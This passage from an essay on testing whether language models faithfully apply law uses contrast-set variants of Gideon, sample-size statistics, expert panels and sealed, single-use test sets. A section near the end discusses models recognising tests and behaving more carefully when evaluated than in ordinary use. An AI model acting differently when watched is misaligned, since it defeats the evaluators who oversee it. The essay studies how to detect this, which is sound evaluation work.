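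A public canon is harder to tamper with than newly written cases, because a company that writes its own can drop those its model fails or word them so that the model passes. Nobody can alter what the Supreme Court decided in 1963, and anyone can check whether a company has left *Scott* out. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, makes a related point about science, that data a scientist accommodated are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated than data the scientist predicted. A company can still train its model on the canon's questions and answers.

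The same stability makes a canon useful for comparing successive versions of a model. If one version gets *Scott* right and the next gets it wrong under the same test conditions, the update has probably damaged something, whether the earlier answer came from memory or from understanding.

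## How can a test of fidelity separate recall from understanding?

A more informative test can still begin with a famous case, as long as the checker also asks about altered versions of it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) gave this method its usual name, *contrast sets*, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. To make a contrast set, someone who knows the subject makes small edits to a test item, usually ones that change the right answer. In one of their examples, a sentence correctly states that two chow dogs of similar colour are face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false and leaves almost everything else unchanged.

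A model gets credit for a contrast set only if it answers every item correctly, including the original. This measure, called *contrast consistency*, is much stricter than average accuracy. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about numbers, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the originals and 54.2 on the edited items, but it got every item right in only 39% of the sets. The researchers also tested one another on four of their ten datasets. They scored at most seven points lower on the edited items than on the originals, so the edits had not made the items much harder. These models are long out of date, but the design suits law well because lawyers already explore a rule by asking what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.

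### Six versions of *Gideon*

The table applies the method to *Gideon*. In every version, the checker asks whether the court violated the accused's right to a lawyer. The U.S. Constitution governs all but the last.

| Version | Facts | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Florida tries Gideon for breaking into a poolroom, refuses him a lawyer and sends him to prison for five years | Yes |
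| New names, date and place | In 1988, Oregon tries Dale Pruitt for breaking into a boathouse, refuses him a lawyer he can't afford and sends him to prison for four years | Yes |
| Irrelevant fact added | The original, except that Gideon has finished school and questions the witnesses with skill | Yes |
| Decisive fact changed | The judge offers Gideon a free lawyer and explains the risks of going without one; Gideon, who is competent, understands them and refuses | No |
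| New case | A court tries a penniless woman without a lawyer for letting her goats graze on a golf course, a misdemeanour that carries up to six months in jail, and fines her $80 | No |
| Invented charter | The original facts, but the only law is a charter that promises a free lawyer to people who face more than ten years in prison; Gideon faces at most five | No |

The checker has to choose a new date and place that leave the answer unchanged. Moving the case to 1950 would change the answer because of *Betts*. Moving it to another country might too, since Justice Black wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion that some countries may not consider the right to a lawyer fundamental. The poolroom and the five-year sentence should also change, since they might be enough to identify the case. A language model can do the rewriting, but someone has to check it. When Demir had a model replace the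 names and citations in 500 passages, 94 of the results failed an automatic check, mostly because the model had changed too much of the text.

An irrelevant fact is most useful in a test if it looks relevant. Under *Betts*, a defendant's schooling or skill in court could count against him. Since *Gideon* it does not, but a model that relies on a general sense of fairness might still count it. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which alters Chinese criminal cases in similar ways, lists the defendant's wealth among the facts that should not affect the outcome. This makes sense for deciding guilt, but under *Gideon* poverty entitles a defendant to a free lawyer. A checker therefore can't take a list of irrelevant facts from another area of law.

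The version in which Gideon refuses a lawyer needs careful wording. In *Faretta*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant may conduct his own defence if he "voluntarily and intelligently elects to do so". A judge may still refuse if the defendant isn't competent to make that choice, according to Justia's *Self-Representation*, a commentary on the Sixth Amendment. If the checker leaves out the judge's warning or Gideon's competence, a lawyer could reasonably give either answer. The checker also has to remove Gideon's own request for a lawyer. *PROSE* (2026), a study that uses a language model to turn guilty defendants into innocent ones, has a good rule for such edits: change one element of the offence, replace any sentence that contradicts the change, and leave the other material facts alone.

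The new case follows *Scott*, so a model that always favours poor defendants will get it wrong. But a model that answers "no" to any unfamiliar story would get it right, and would probably pass the charter version too. Both versions therefore need a companion with the opposite answer. In the new case's companion, the judge sends the goat owner to jail for a month. In the charter version's companion, the charter stays the same but the accused faces twelve years.

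The charter and its country should have invented names, although no outsider can be certain that a name is new to a model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this about its own computer-generated names. The clause matters more than the names because, under it, a model that merely recalls *Gideon* will give the wrong answer.

### What each pattern indicates

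| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the versions that name Gideon and end in "yes" are right | The model recalls the result when it recognizes the name or the wording |
| All the "yes" versions are right and all the "no" versions wrong | The model remembers how the story ends, or associates poor defendants with winning |
| Only the version with the irrelevant fact is wrong | The model knows the rule but gives weight to facts that the rule excludes |
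| Only the charter version is wrong | The model knows the American rule and its limits but prefers them to the text in front of it |
| The charter version is right, but the refusal and the goat case are wrong | The model follows explicit instructions but doesn't know the limits that courts have set |
| The original is wrong and the altered versions are right | The question may be faulty, or the model may expect a trick when it sees a famous name |
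| Everything is right | The model may be applying the principle, or may have learned each of these limits separately |

Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set has "solely negative predictive power". Failing it shows that a model draws the line in the wrong place, but passing can't confirm that the line is right, because nobody can write every nearby case. A model can also pass a single set by luck. If it gets each version right 90% of the time, independently, it will get all six in a set right 53% of the time. The checker therefore needs many sets, built from different cases.

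Answers can also change for no good reason. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of human rights cases the same and asked models about a different article of the European Convention. On one pair of articles, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers only reworded the question, the verdict still changed in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases. A legal test needs a control that only rewords the question, or the checker will credit the model for changes that have nothing to do with the law.

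Sadhu and colleagues' percentages are hard to judge without the correct answers. Two articles can require the same verdict on the same facts, so even a perfect model would not change its answer every time the article changed. They acknowledge this and regard cases with different correct answers as the cleaner test. The charter meets that condition because the checker wrote its clause to require a different result. Sadhu and colleagues also found that models nearly always named the article they had been asked about, whether or not the article affected the verdict, so a model may cite the charter without applying it.

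The checker should mark each answer against the expected one and not just count changes. One of Chen and colleagues' measures gives credit whenever the answer changes after a legally important edit. By that measure, a model would pass if it wrongly ruled against Gideon in the original and wrongly ruled for him after he refuses a lawyer.

Each version should also go to the model in a separate conversation. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did this when it swapped legally irrelevant facts, so that a model couldn't compare one version with another. The people who write the edits should not keep trying them on a model until it fails. Gardner and colleagues avoided this because it fits the test to one model's weaknesses.

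### How many pairs and how many new cases

Suppose a checker has 200 published cases and one altered version of each. A model gets both versions right in 150 pairs and both wrong in 20. In 24 pairs it gets only the original right, and in 6 only the altered version. It therefore scores 87% on the originals and 78% on the altered versions:

gap = (24 − 6) / 200 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points

Only the 30 pairs with different outcomes help to show whether the gap is due to chance. If the alteration made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test, which Demir also used to compare models, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6:

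*p* = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.001

Here C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 30. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 4 to 14 points.

The same 9-point gap would be much weaker evidence if the model got only the original right in 60 pairs and only the altered version right in 42, because *p* would be about 0.09. A checker should publish these two counts along with the gap.

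A small *p* makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. If the answer is "yes" for most of the originals and "no" for most of the altered versions, a model that leans towards "yes" will score higher on the originals without remembering anything. The checker can prevent this by including cases such as *Scott*, where the defendant loses in the original but goes to jail and wins in the altered version. The altered versions may also be harder than the originals, so lawyers should answer both for comparison.

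The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten alterations of *Gideon* are not, because one misunderstanding could lead to wrong answers on all of them. Tighidet and colleagues had a similar problem because they asked 12 questions about each document. They estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random instead of single questions. A legal checker could likewise draw whole cases, each with all its alterations.

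Newly written cases call for a different calculation, because the checker wants to know how often the model will be wrong and not just whether it does worse on unfamiliar material. Suppose the checker allows no failures and wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A model that was wrong exactly 5% of the time would pass *n* independent cases with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the checker needs

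0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 59, or 93 if one failure is allowed. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 cases with no failures. Ten passes in a row can be strong evidence against pure memorization, as the likelihood calculation showed, but they only establish that the error rate is below about 26%.

A test that allows no failures will also often fail good systems. A model that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 cases. The checker should set the number of cases and permitted failures in advance. If a developer can keep taking new tests until the system passes one, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

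The result applies only to the kinds of case the checker sampled. If 2% of real disputes turn on the difference between a fine and a jail sentence, a random sample of 59 disputes has a 30% chance of containing none of them. A checker who cares about such distinctions has to test them deliberately and report those results separately.

### Who decides the right answer?

The hardest problem is that new cases have no official answers. The Supreme Court decided *Gideon*, but no court has ruled on the goats.

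The easiest solution is to stay close to settled law. Hardly any lawyer would dispute the expected answers in the table, because the Supreme Court has already decided how refusing a lawyer and paying a fine affect the right. The answers are therefore easy to produce and reliable. However, a model may have memorized the rule from *Scott* as a single sentence, and applying that sentence to a case about goats is easy. Cases like this test whether a model can apply a known rule to unfamiliar facts, but not what it does when no known rule settles the question.

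To separate recall from understanding, the checker needs cases that require lawyers to use judgement. Suppose a court gives a poor defendant a lawyer who can reach him during the trial only by text message. Five lawyers could decide whether this satisfies the Sixth Amendment, each working alone and without seeing the model's answer. They would also write down their reasons and what fact would change their minds. If all five agree, the checker has a usable answer.

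If the five lawyers split three to two, the checker should record the split instead of treating the majority as correct. A majority of five would be right about 99% of the time if each lawyer were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, but lawyers learn from the same casebooks and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Some questions may also have no settled answer. A panel asked about Aubrey Scott's case in 1978 might well have split, as the justices did a year later.

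The model should therefore be able to answer that the law is unsettled. This is the best answer when the panel splits and a mistake when the panel is unanimous. Giving a definite answer when the panel splits is also a mistake, and the two are not equally serious. Demir, who gave models a similar option, points out that a confident wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while needless caution takes up a lawyer's time looking something up. Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse the wrong citation is, and tried weights of 1, 5 and 10. The best way of combining two models depended on the weight.

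Discarding every case on which the panel disagrees would be simpler, but it would leave only the easy cases. A checker who does this should at least report how many cases the panel disagreed on.

Even unanimous panels make mistakes, and a few mistakes can cause a perfect interpreter to fail a strict test. If 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, it has only a 17% chance of matching all 59. It is reasonable to recheck the cases a model fails, but rechecking those alone can only raise its score. The panel should also review some of the cases the model passed, without being told which cases are passes and which are failures.

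The third option is to invent the law as well as the facts. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* used statutes that a program generated from nonsense words. Each rule stated only that anything of one kind was also of another kind, so the answers followed indisputably from logic, but there was nothing to interpret.

A charter in ordinary English is more realistic but brings back the ambiguity. If the charter promises a lawyer to people who face more than ten years in prison, it is unclear whether that includes someone on trial for two offences that each carry a maximum of six years. The test designer can settle this in the charter's text, or invent an earlier decision that settles it and see whether the model follows that decision. Using several invented decisions would come closer to testing fidelity, because the accepted meaning of a real constitution also depends on its case law. But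 they can't show whether the model knows the real case law.

These methods work best together but scored separately. Settled variants can supply most of the data, and an invented charter can show whether the model follows a text that contradicts its memory. The panel's cases are closest to what a real interpreter does, but their answers are the least certain. A pooled score would hide a model's poor results on the panel's cases if it did well on the other two.

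A company that wrote its model's constitution has an advantage in testing fidelity, because it can declare what a clause means. It should write down its answers to the test cases before it sees the model's, or it may be tempted to decide that the constitution meant whatever the model said. Outside readers should also check that the text supports those answers, since a company can misread its own constitution.

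### Keeping new cases new

Test cases become less useful as people and models read them, and testing a commercial model reveals them to the company that runs it, so the safest rule is to use each case once. Writers could produce a large pool of cases at one time, and the checker could seal the pool and draw each test from it at random, so that cases would be comparable from year to year. Four tests a year with 59 cases each would use 236 cases. If a third of the drafts failed review, as with GSM1k, the writers would have to draft about 350.

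The developer should not have the cases or the answers. The model needs only the questions, so the answers can stay with the checker or an independent body. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe two arrangements for private testing. In one, a trusted organisation runs the model. In the other, a secure computing environment brings the model and the test together. Both take time and money, which limits how often anyone can run a test and puts developers of open models at a disadvantage. Companies are also reluctant to share their models' parameters.

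A sealed set can become less useful as a test even if nobody leaks a case. Each time a developer sees a score, adjusts the model and tries again, the developer learns a little about the set. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to slow this down. The developer has a practice set, and the checker keeps a sealed one. If a model's scores on the two are close, the developer learns only that the practice score holds up. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the sealed score with random noise added. Each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone, the checker retires the set.

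The method allows many more tests on the same sealed set, but the set has to be large. With 59 cases, a single answer changes the score by 1.7 points, and enough noise to hide the answers would also hide most real improvements. The method also doesn't protect against a developer who obtains the questions. For a small set of legal cases, using each case only once is simpler and safer.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the numbers that a model computes from a question instead of the question's words, which would make single use less necessary. The answers could appear in plain text, since nobody could match them to the unreadable questions. Storage seems manageable. For one older model, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression.

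The security of this method is less certain. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that recover a question's words from such numbers, though the attacks work much less well on many newer models. The checker would also need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The proposal is promising for open models, but it is not yet ready for an important legal test.

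### Models that recognize a test

A model may also recognize that it is taking a test, even if every case is new. GPT-5.2's reasoning about hidden tests and Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of the ARC colour code show that models can learn a good deal about well-known tests. A neat story about a poor defendant, followed by a yes-or-no question, would also be easy to recognize as a test.

If a model is more careful during tests than in ordinary use, its test answers might show what it can do but not what it usually does. Anthropic's researchers raised the same concern about their misconduct scenarios. The checker can reduce the problem by putting some cases into realistic requests, such as a letter from a worried relative or a file of court papers, and comparing the results with those from the plain versions. The checker can also review a sample of the model's real work. None of this can prove that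 the model didn't notice the test, since it may notice without saying so.

### How much should the public see?

Keeping the cases secret protects the test, but it also prevents people from seeing how a system that may affect their rights was tested. Courts normally publish their reasons so that others can criticize them, and people subject to an AI interpreter have a similar interest in knowing which answers it had to give and who chose them. Secrecy can also hide mistakes like those in SWE-bench Pro.

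If the checker uses each case only once, it has little reason to keep the cases secret afterwards. It can publish the whole set after testing, including the expected answers, the panel's votes and reasons, and everything the model got wrong. Later models may learn from these cases, but the checker won't reuse them. Publishing also gives developers more examples to imitate, so the writers have to keep varying the cases, or a model could pass the next test through shallow generalization.

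The public also needs to know that nobody changed the cases after seeing the results. Before testing, the checker can publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one word. Once the file is public, anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare the two. Lawyers chosen by different sides, including critics of the developer, could read the cases while they are still secret. The method, the pass mark and a few sample cases can be public from the start, since none of them gives away an answer.
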